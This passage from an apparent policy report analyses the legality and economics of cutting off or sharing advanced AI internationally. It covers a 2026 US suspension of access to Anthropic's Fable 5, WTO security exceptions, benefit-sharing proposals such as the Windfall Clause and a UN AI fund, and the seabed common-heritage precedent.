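The severity of the flaw remains disputed. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, but the company ran those tests itself and wanted access to its product restored. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told members of Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted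 that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

American law may not have allowed the order. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country only if the owner "releases" it. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But people can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible for weights and for particular dangerous answers, but much less clear for all use of a model. An American company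 sued over the order on June 23.

European politicians took the shutdown as a warning. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, said that Europe couldn't remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Rambler's *Один запрет США вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on a few powerful models. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier came closest to a legal objection, saying that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, but he named no rule that the United States had broken.

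The case was mild because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. But Washington used its influence again that same month. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said that this "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

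### Trade law and the security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, including chips. Article XI forbids most bans and restrictions on exports, and Article I requires a member to treat all other members alike. A licensing system that keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China but not Japan conflicts with both, so the United States needs an exception.

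The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken during "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself whether its actions qualify.

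In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that it could judge for itself whether an emergency existed, rather than leave that decision to the government restricting trade. Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel said an emergency meant something like armed conflict, latent armed conflict or heightened tension, and more than an ordinary political or economic quarrel. If an emergency exists, the government decides what is necessary, but it must act in good faith. It must say what security interest it is protecting, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection to that interest. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 were plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly related to it.

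The United States could probably defend its chip controls on China under this test. Advanced chips have military uses, so it could rely on the clause about military supplies without proving an emergency. Relying on the emergency clause would be riskier. In 2022 other panels rejected American security defences of steel tariffs and of labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, because they found the tensions involved were not grave enough. China filed a WTO complaint about the chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on it.

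Caps on chip exports to friendly countries, like those in the Diffusion Rule, would be harder to justify. Because the United States has no emergency in its relations with Switzerland, it would have to argue that the caps stopped Swiss companies from passing chips or computing power to China. A panel that asked only for a plausible connection might accept this. Even if the United States lost, it could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments.

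Remote access to a model looks more like a service than a good. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has a security exception, Article XIV *bis*, in almost the same words as the GATT's. But the United States might not need it, because the GATS has no general ban on export restrictions like the GATT's Article XI, and its main rules protect foreign suppliers and do little for foreign customers. If a Brazilian hospital lost access to Fable 5, Brazil would struggle to name a GATS obligation that the United States had broken. A Brazilian company that used Fable 5 to serve American clients would have a better argument, since the order put it at a disadvantage against American competitors.

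In that case the United States would have to defend the order's breadth. The Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but restricted foreigners from every country. The United States could answer that a Chinese agency might gain access through a customer in Brazil. That argument is plausible enough for the 2019 test, which doesn't require a government to choose the least restrictive measure. A country that runs its hospitals on a rented model therefore has less protection under trade law than one that buys its own chips.

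### When economic pressure becomes unlawful

Cutting off AI could also be unlawful intervention, but only if it meets the demanding test for coercion. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ considered American economic measures that included ending aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and imposing a trade embargo. It held that these did not breach the customary rule on intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty obliges it to. The embargo did breach a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A written promise of supply would therefore protect a country that depends on foreign AI much better than the customary rule does.

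The June directive wasn't coercion in this sense, because Washington demanded nothing from foreign governments. Suppose it told Canada to repeal a tax on technology companies or lose access to every American AI model, at a time when Canadian hospitals and banks couldn't run without them. Canada could cite the General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which condemns economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. The United States would cite *Nicaragua*, and Canada could respond that losing AGI, unlike losing sugar sales, might leave a government unable to govern. Canada's argument seems stronger if the threat is sudden and there is no substitute, but no court has accepted it, and governments often make milder trade threats.

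### Claims to science, development and technology

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The covenant binds more than 170 states, including China, which ratified it in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so its only duty under the covenant is not to defeat its purpose.

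Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. States bound by the covenant must take steps towards this right within the resources they have, including through international cooperation. In 2020, the UN committee that monitors the covenant issued non-binding guidance on science, in which it urged richer states to help poorer ones benefit. Neither the guidance nor Article 15 requires China to give Kenya a particular model. The right is most useful to people against their own government, for instance if a ministry bought an AI doctor and denied it to a minority.

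The Declaration on the Right to Development deals more directly with inequality between countries. The General Assembly adopted it in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. It says that states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, but as a declaration it creates no obligation by itself. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes the right to development binding, but only on African states, which are not the ones withholding AI.

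Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires developed members, including the United States, to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed members. Malawi qualifies, but India, Brazil and Kenya don't. Governments only have to provide incentives, so an American tax break for companies that train engineers in Malawi could satisfy the duty even if no AI model were transferred. Developed members report on their incentives every year, and poorer members have long complained that many of the programmes transfer little technology. The article doesn't clearly bind China, which calls itself a developing country.

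A lawyer for a poor country would not win a case for access to a frontier model with any of these texts, but would do best to use them together in a negotiation, as evidence that most states have already accepted the principle of sharing.

### Why growing richer breaks no rule

By the earlier growth calculation, a country could come to produce most of the world's output simply by growing faster than others, and no rule of international law would prohibit this. Sovereign equality doesn't require equal wealth. The ICJ's predecessor held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed, so another government would have to point to a treaty or custom that limits growth, and none exists. The ICJ took the same approach even to weapons in *Nicaragua*, finding that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself unless the state has accepted one.

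The European Union can fine a company that abuses a dominant position in its market, and it could apply that law to an American AI developer. International law has no equivalent rule for a dominant state. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist often called a founder of international law, argued in 1625 that a neighbour's growing power doesn't justify war against it, and modern law is at least as strict about going to war.

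Other states can object to how the leading state gains or uses its lead, for example if it steals designs, breaks trade commitments or uses its wealth to coerce them. If it does nothing of this kind, they can only compete, bargain or try to persuade it to accept new obligations. For anyone worried about AGI, this may be the largest gap in existing law, because other countries could be permanently harmed even if no one has legally wronged them.

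### Building AI at home

Countries that can't compel others to supply AI can try to depend on them less. India holds that each nation may shape its own AI ecosystem, which is legally correct because each state decides its own industrial policy. But this doesn't oblige anyone to sell India chips, and the Diffusion Rule would have capped India's supply without denying its freedom to build AI.

Three public programmes fund computing capacity for AI. The European Commission announced its plan for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, as part of an effort to raise €200 billion for AI. India approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 and expanded its pool of chips in 2025. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025.

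| Programme | Cost | Computing power | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (planned) | €20 billion fund | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | American chip designs, mostly made in Taiwan |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | More than 38,000 chips, rented out at subsidised prices | Imported chips, many from Nvidia |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | £225 million | 5,448 chips | Nvidia |

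The European plan would provide about 13 times as many chips as India's programme, and one gigafactory would have about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI. Yet the largest programme depends on American chips as much as the smallest does. Europe could lose its supply of new chips for the same reasons it lost Fable 5.

The Decoder reports that European researchers drew opposite lessons from the June shutdown. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants Europe to invest jointly in models and chip design, as it once did in Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable 5, and would rather it secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that France's Mistral has "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity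 it would need.

Customers may not accept the first approach. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that the EU relies on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, and that most European companies still put performance first. A government that forced hospitals and manufacturers to use weaker domestic models would make them accept worse performance every year to protect against a cut-off that might never come.

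A state can achieve a cheaper kind of technological sovereignty by owning enough chips to keep essential services running on open-weight models if it loses access to better ones. India's 38,000 chips could run many of these services, even though they are too few to compete at the frontier. A foreign government would then have less leverage from threatening to cut off access, at least until the chips wore out or developers stopped publishing good weights.

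Röttger's approach requires a state to have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips, and the EU has a market that American companies want to keep. Malawi has neither, and for now it depends on what the leading countries choose to offer.

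## Three ways to share the benefits: computing power, access and money

A leading country that wants poorer ones to gain from AI can give them the means to build it, let them use existing systems, or pay them part of the income. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the many proposals for benefit sharing this way in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group.

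People prefer different options because they have different goals. An aid agency that hopes to raise farmers' incomes may be happy with a cheap chatbot or cash, but a government that wants technological sovereignty will ask for chips and engineers. Leading states have their own motives, such as winning allies and customers.

### Sharing the means to build AI

Building a model takes chips, engineers, data and knowledge of training methods. Dennis and colleagues think computing power is attractive to share because recipients can use it for almost any AI project. Several states could pool their chips, much as European states share particle accelerators at CERN, and reserve time on them for developers from poorer countries. Governments, charities or cloud companies could also pay part of those developers' computing bills.

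A donor has to choose between giving chips and giving cloud time. Chips keep working if the two governments fall out, but the donor can't easily see what the recipient does with them. Cloud time needs no large investment. It is safer for the donor because the provider can monitor its use, but less secure for the recipient because the provider can withdraw it overnight.

Computing power is of little use by itself. A university in Malawi that received a thousand chips would also need steady electricity, a fast connection, data in local languages and people who can train models. Donors can pay to train people, but many then leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Open collections of data help with languages that big developers neglect, and the Canadian company Cohere's Aya project gathered text in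 dozens of them. But the largest known training sets contain the equivalent of about 128 million books, far more than such projects can supply.

The cost depends on what the recipient wants to build. OpenAI used about $78 million worth of computing power to train GPT-4, and Google used $191 million worth for Gemini Ultra. Dennis and colleagues expected a single training run to cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Few donors would pay that much for another country's model. Adapting an open-weight model to give medical advice in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, would cost far less and might do more good.

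Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities, because chips that train a medical model can train one that helps hackers or weapon makers. If more developers compete at the frontier, each may feel more pressure to skip safety tests. Cloud companies could check what kind of work their customers run, and chip designers could build controls into the hardware. But a country that accepts these checks lets foreigners supervise its AI industry, which is a large part of what it wanted to avoid.

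### Sharing access to finished systems

Most people can benefit from a model without building one. A developer can offer an application such as ChatGPT, an API that lets local companies build their own products with the model, or the model's weights. The developer can charge poorer users less, or a government can subsidise their access.

Price was a serious barrier to access in January 2025, when ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading developer varied its prices by local income, partly because customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI moved toward local pricing in August 2025, when it launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5.

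Governments have done much less. The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreigners buy American goods, authorised only about $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Donors could subsidise AI for poorer countries, as they already subsidise vaccines through Gavi, an international alliance.

Subsidies might also pay for something that would happen anyway. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using a model of a given quality has fallen quickly. Companies also have a commercial reason to offer their models in India and Nigeria.

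The market is much worse at reaching people who are offline. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. One study in the region found that 47% of city residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Free AI would therefore help educated people in cities first and could widen the gap between them and everyone else, so Dennis and colleagues would start with internet connections and narrow applications for health or farming. Such applications are also harder to misuse than a general model.

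A country becomes dependent more easily through access than through chips or money, because the provider keeps the model and can withdraw it. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 took only hours. Dennis and colleagues also describe a less obvious kind of pressure, in which a leading state restricts trade that would otherwise have spread the technology, then offers to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. The state could call this benefit sharing even if the recipient ended up worse off than under free trade.

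Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to strengthen the United States and China for this reason. They compare it to foreign aid, which powers also use to compete for influence, but recipients would have fewer middle powers to turn to as alternative suppliers. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

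Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand both access to frontier models and the means to develop AI locally. India might well get both. Congo, a much smaller market, would have to join a group of buyers large enough that OpenAI would not want to lose their business.

### Sharing the money

Cash is more flexible than chips or access. A government can spend it on computing power, teachers or malaria nets, and the transfer doesn't give anyone access to a dangerous model. Recipients need little technology to use it. But money can't buy chips that an exporting country refuses to license, and it gives the recipient no say over how AI develops.

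The simplest way to raise the money would be for governments to tax AI companies and increase their aid budgets. Governments' record on aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Companies could give directly, but their shareholders would probably object.

Somebody would also have to decide who gets what. If every state received the same amount, each Tuvaluan's share would be about 140,000 times each Indian's. Equal payments per person would avoid this but would give a Swiss banker as much as a Congolese miner. Payments to governments may end up with officials and their friends, especially where courts and newspapers are weak. A donor can bypass governments by paying citizens directly, perhaps through their phones, but then foreigners would decide how to distribute what might be one of the country's largest sources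 of income.

### The Windfall Clause

Under the best-known plan for sharing AI profits, companies promise the money before they have it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract under which a company gives away a rising share of its yearly profits once they pass set fractions of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. *Democratising AI* (2023) places the clause between philanthropy, which is inconsistent, and taxation, which may not be enough if a few companies earn monopoly profits.

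The clause has brackets, like an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustration. The last two columns show what a company would pay on pre-tax profits equal to 2% of gross world product, taken here as $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share given away | Payment as a share of gross world product | Payment in dollars |
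|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% | $10.8 billion |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0% | $0 |
| Total | | 0.209% | $250.8 billion |

For a company in the third bracket, with profits of p% of gross world product, the payment as a percentage of gross world product is:

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × (p − 1)

With p = 2 this gives 0.209%. The company would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about a tenth of it. Shared equally among everyone alive, that would be about $30 each a year. If it went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, who live on less than about $3 a day, each would get about $300 a year.

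O'Keefe and colleagues tie the brackets to gross world product because a profit that looks enormous today may look ordinary in a much richer world. The small payments in the second bracket are partly meant to give the charity that receives them time to set up its procedures, and to make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that bracket. The bracket now begins at about $120 billion a year, which several technology companies earn before tax, so the payments could start as soon as one of them signed.

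Signing was supposed to be cheap because a windfall was unlikely. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They put the expected cost of its promise, in 2019, at about $650 million. A discount rate of exactly 10% would give nearer $1 billion, but either sum is small for a company that might earn so much. They also use the low expected cost to argue that directors who promise away profits would not breach their duty to the company. American courts generally defer to directors' business judgment and assess a decision by what the directors knew at the time. For example, Facebook's 2005 grant of stock options to Mark Zuckerberg was lawful, even though he later made more than $5 billion from them.

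This argument weakens as AGI gets closer. If the chance of a windfall rose from 1% to 20%, the expected cost would grow from $650 million to $13 billion, even if the profits came no sooner. A board would find that harder to justify to shareholders, so companies had the most reason to sign when few people took AGI seriously.

No company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. Bova, Müller and Harack found in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that companies would benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and would join more often when the race to build AI was more dangerous. Their result comes from a mathematical model of competition, but real companies also have to answer to investors and worry about rivals that don't sign.

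OpenAI came closest, originally capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above the cap to go to its non-profit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The non-profit may do well under this arrangement if profits are ordinary. If they are as extreme as the cap was meant for, it would probably get much less, because it would receive about a quarter of the gains instead of nearly everything above the cap. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against shareholders' interests but doesn't oblige them to give away any profits.

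OpenAI's retreat suggests that a promise made in advance needs someone outside the company who can enforce it. The Windfall Clause would be a contract with the body that receives the money, and that body could sue to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group to prevent a company from hiding them in a subsidiary.

### Newer proposals for sharing profits

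Some newer proposals don't depend on a company's promise. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version of the "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys shares in AI companies, chip makers and other suppliers and distributes the dividends abroad. The fund would grow with the AI companies, so it would have the most to pay out when AI was disrupting people's livelihoods. It could also buy shares in listed companies without anyone's permission.

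The weakness is that shares are expensive, so a fund with $3 billion could buy only 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion. If that company later earned $2.4 trillion a year and paid all of it out, the fund would receive about $7 billion a year, far less than the $250 billion due under the Windfall Clause. Governments would have to put in much more money, and do so before investors had bid up the shares.

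Dennis and colleagues also suggest a global fund that takes contributions from AI companies and leading states and gives grants to poorer countries. One fund would be simpler than dozens of separate aid programmes, and a company might contribute more willingly if its rivals did too. The Windfall Trust, an idea that grew out of the Windfall Clause, would hold a percentage of the returns from advanced AI for everyone alive. Both would need voluntary donors or governments willing to tax.

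### The UN's proposed fund

The United Nations has asked for a much smaller sum, $3 billion. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). The fund would help developing countries with skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. In remarks published by the United Nations, he said the target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

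The target is a request, and it is unclear how much governments or companies had pledged by the end of 2026. Even the full amount would be less than 50 cents per person in the developing world and would not cover one of the EU's planned gigafactories, which average about €4 billion each if the EU builds all five. The fund could pay for training courses, shared data and modest amounts of cloud time, but it could not enable Kenya or Bangladesh to compete in developing frontier AI.

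Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund to bridge technology* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a related UN network through which countries would exchange expertise on AI. Nominating an existing institute costs a government very little, so the nominations are weak evidence of how many countries would pay into a fund.

### How much poorer economies could gain

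In 2026, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published very different estimates of how much AI could help poorer countries. The World Bank said in August that developing countries could gain a century of development in a decade, provided they act quickly on shortages of electricity, internet connections and skills. The IMF said in July that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade "under the right circumstances", as the Straits Times put it.

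A gain of 4% over ten years adds about 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth, which is useful, but few families would notice it from year to year. The World Bank's figure is far higher. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about seven times as large in a century. Doing that in a decade would take growth of about 22% a year, which no large economy has sustained for that long. The Bank may have meant health and schooling as well as income, and some of those can improve faster.

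The IMF's estimate is safer to plan around because it assumes much less about how quickly countries can build power stations and train people. The World Bank's conditions also show a limit of Guterres's proposal, which lists skills but doesn't mention electricity or internet connections. Those cost far more than $3 billion to provide.

### The moral case for sharing

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By contrast, after Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use these examples in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* to introduce their claim that everyone in the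 world is entitled to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI.

The first of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments is about human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They argue that people who lack food, health care or schooling have a claim to technology when it is the best practical way to provide them. This argument is strong but limited, because AI isn't yet essential for most of these needs and the claim ends once people's basic needs are met.

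The argument from beneficence has no such limit. It holds that people ought to do an enormous amount of good when they can do so with little sacrifice, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think AI developers are often in that position. To developers who may object that AI costs billions to build, they answer that the cost should be judged against the size of the benefit, though they admit that some philosophers count only what the giver loses.

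Their third argument is about luck. No child chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. If that is unfair, luckier people have some duty to reduce the difference, and a technology that could make countries much richer is an effective way to do it. Some philosophers accept that the situation is unfair but deny that anyone who didn't cause it has a duty to fix it.

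The fourth argument fits AI especially well. Every invention depends on earlier knowledge, and AI depends on the logic of Leibniz and Boole, publicly funded science, miners, teachers, power grids and a vast amount of text that other people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that all these contributors should get something back. It is harder to see what a fisherman on a remote island contributed. They answer that nobody can measure each person's part, so the practical course is to share the benefits widely. That is a sensible policy, but it doesn't prove that the fisherman is entitled to anything.

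Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the rules of world trade need to be justified, much as governments have to justify laws to their citizens, because these rules are binding, people can't avoid them, and they shape people's lives. They think the present rules fail that test, partly because rich countries often protect their own industries while poorer ones can't. They conclude that companies that have done well under these rules have a special reason to help the people who haven't.

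These arguments support sharing in principle but don't settle how much to share. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would be asked to contribute, so he is arguing partly against his employer's financial interest. But the paper also accepts that ordinary sales can sometimes be enough if prices don't keep people out, so an AI company could agree with all of its arguments and change very little.

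### Objections to sharing

Developers can argue that they deserve the rewards of AI because they made it and took the risks. Article 27 also protects authors' material interests in their scientific work. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't owe payment for a public good just because they happened to benefit from it. By that reasoning, AI companies might owe nothing for the world's stock of knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that these companies benefit deliberately, by collecting public knowledge on an industrial scale and selling products made from it. They accept that developers may deserve more than other people, but reject a right to keep all of the benefit. Under the Windfall Clause, a company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would keep about 90% of them before tax.

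Another objection is that sharing would discourage innovation. If investors expect to lose much of what they earn, they will invest less, and poor countries may have to wait longer for useful AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that developers need a fair return. Some kinds of sharing hardly affect incentives, such as charging less in countries where almost nobody could pay the full price. Governments can also reward developers for serving poor countries by offering prizes or committing in advance to buy a useful product. The objection is stronger against a large levy on profits. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause might reduce reinvestment, though they point out that a company with profits above 1% of gross world product could still make very large investments.

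Voters may object that their government should look after its own citizens first. American taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI, and American workers may lose their jobs to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh address this objection only indirectly. They accept that states have special duties to their own people, and note that some philosophers think countries owe each other less, as a matter of justice, than fellow citizens do. But they argue that the present world falls short of even these weaker standards. When a poor state can't meet its people's basic needs, they think the duty passes to others who can.

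A country can also put its own citizens first and still share the benefits. If the company in the earlier example were American, the 21% federal tax on its $2.4 trillion of profits would raise about $500 billion, roughly twice what the Windfall Clause would send to the whole world. Taxes mainly benefit the people of the country that collects them. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to the same company's AI couldn't claim American unemployment benefits or vote for the politicians who set them. She would have to rely on the Philippine government, which might collect little or no tax from the company.

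## What existing treaties on shared resources achieved

Most schemes for sharing AI's benefits between countries are voluntary. People who want a firmer duty often call for states to treat AGI as the common heritage of humankind. Under this principle, a resource belongs to no state and everyone is entitled to a share of its gains. States have applied it in treaties on the deep seabed and the Moon, and have accepted related duties in treaties on continental shelves, ocean life and pandemics. Poorer countries have so far received almost no money under these treaties. Commercial mining has not begun on the deep seabed or the Moon, and the United States has stayed out of most of the treaties that specify a share.

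### Common heritage on the deep seabed

Parts of the deep Pacific floor hold nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that rich countries might soon divide this wealth among themselves, and proposed that it belong to everyone. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 adopted his idea in Part XI, reproduced in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*. Under Article 136, the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction, called the Area, and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind". Article 137 forbids states and companies from appropriating either. Article 140 requires the International Seabed Authority, which manages the Area, to share the financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing countries.

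The original terms were demanding. A company applying to mine had to identify two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. If the Enterprise couldn't buy mining technology on the open market, the applicant had to sell it the technology on fair commercial terms. Other provisions limited production to protect countries with mines on land. After a review, three-quarters of the parties could change the mining rules for everyone.

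President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of Part XI, which governs deep seabed mining, as *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts. Most other industrialised countries signed but were slow to ratify. From 1990 the UN secretary-general held 15 rounds of talks to win them over. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* describes how the talks were shaped by two changes since 1982. Governments had come to prefer markets, and commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century. Poor countries therefore no longer expected to lose much income soon by agreeing to the better terms that rich countries wanted.

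The resulting treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. It ended compulsory technology transfer. ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 5. Transfer of Technology* reprints the new rules, under which developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to help, on commercial terms that protect intellectual property. An American critic quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment* objects to this remaining duty. He argues that a buyer would fail on the open market only if it refused to pay the market price or seemed unable to keep trade secrets. An AI developer could make the same argument about a government that wanted to buy its model's weights.

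The 1994 agreement also let groups of states on the Authority's governing council block decisions. It reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy, which meant the United States if it joined. Germany, France, Japan and Britain had joined by 1997, and UNCLOS now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved UNCLOS.

The International Seabed Authority has had no mining income to share. It has signed exploration contracts with 22 contractors (Abdul Malik, *Navigating The Legal Depths Of Deep-Sea Mining*, 2026), but it has been drafting the rules for commercial mining since 2014 and still hasn't finished (Mondaq, *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*). Its members also haven't settled how much miners will pay or how to divide the money. *The benefit sharing regime of the International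 Seabed Authority* (German Environment Agency, 2025) criticises the Authority's approach to the payments and proposes alternatives. So far, developing countries have received mainly training places, which contractors have to provide.

### American licensing since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in the Area. The United States relies on a 1980 law that Congress meant as a stopgap until the UNCLOS negotiations ended. Congress paired the law with a tax of 0.75% of the minerals' value, to be paid into a fund for other countries, but the tax lapsed in 1990 before anyone had mined anything.

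According to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together in January 2026. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, an area the size of Lithuania. In November the company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

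The company also still operates within the international system through two other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, which hold exploration contracts with the Authority. The American application overlaps with some of their areas. When the Authority began to investigate whether the subsidiaries had broken their contracts, both brought cases against it in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. These are the first such cases the chamber has heard, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), and its interim orders of July 18 left the main dispute undecided.

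Petrovich (2026), in *The seabed is not a no-man's land*, accuses the United States of trying to appropriate what belongs to all humanity. The legal case is credible but uncertain. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration that the seabed is common heritage, and it treats much of UNCLOS as customary law, as Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes. But it has rejected Part XI since 1982, and a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can avoid being bound by it.

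In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) leaves aside the question of ownership and argues that customary law requires even states outside a treaty to prevent harm, take due care and assess the environmental effects before mining, partly because sediment drifts beyond any licensed area. If he is right, those states can avoid the duty to share but not responsibility for damage. The same would probably be true of AI, because existing law provides some basis for a duty to prevent serious harm but almost none for a duty to share income.

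### The Article 82 formula

UNCLOS also contains a formula for sharing income from a resource that a state controls. A coastal state has exclusive rights over the minerals on its continental shelf, which can extend more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Countries with wide shelves wanted those rights to cover the whole shelf, while landlocked countries and others wanted the Area to begin at 200 miles. Under the compromise, coastal states keep their rights beyond 200 miles but pay part of the value of what they extract there.

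Sodir, Norway's offshore directorate, publishes the text of the formula in Article 82. If t is the number of years since production began at a site, the yearly payment as a percentage of output value is:

0 for t ≤ 5; t − 5 for 6 ≤ t ≤ 12; 7 for t > 12

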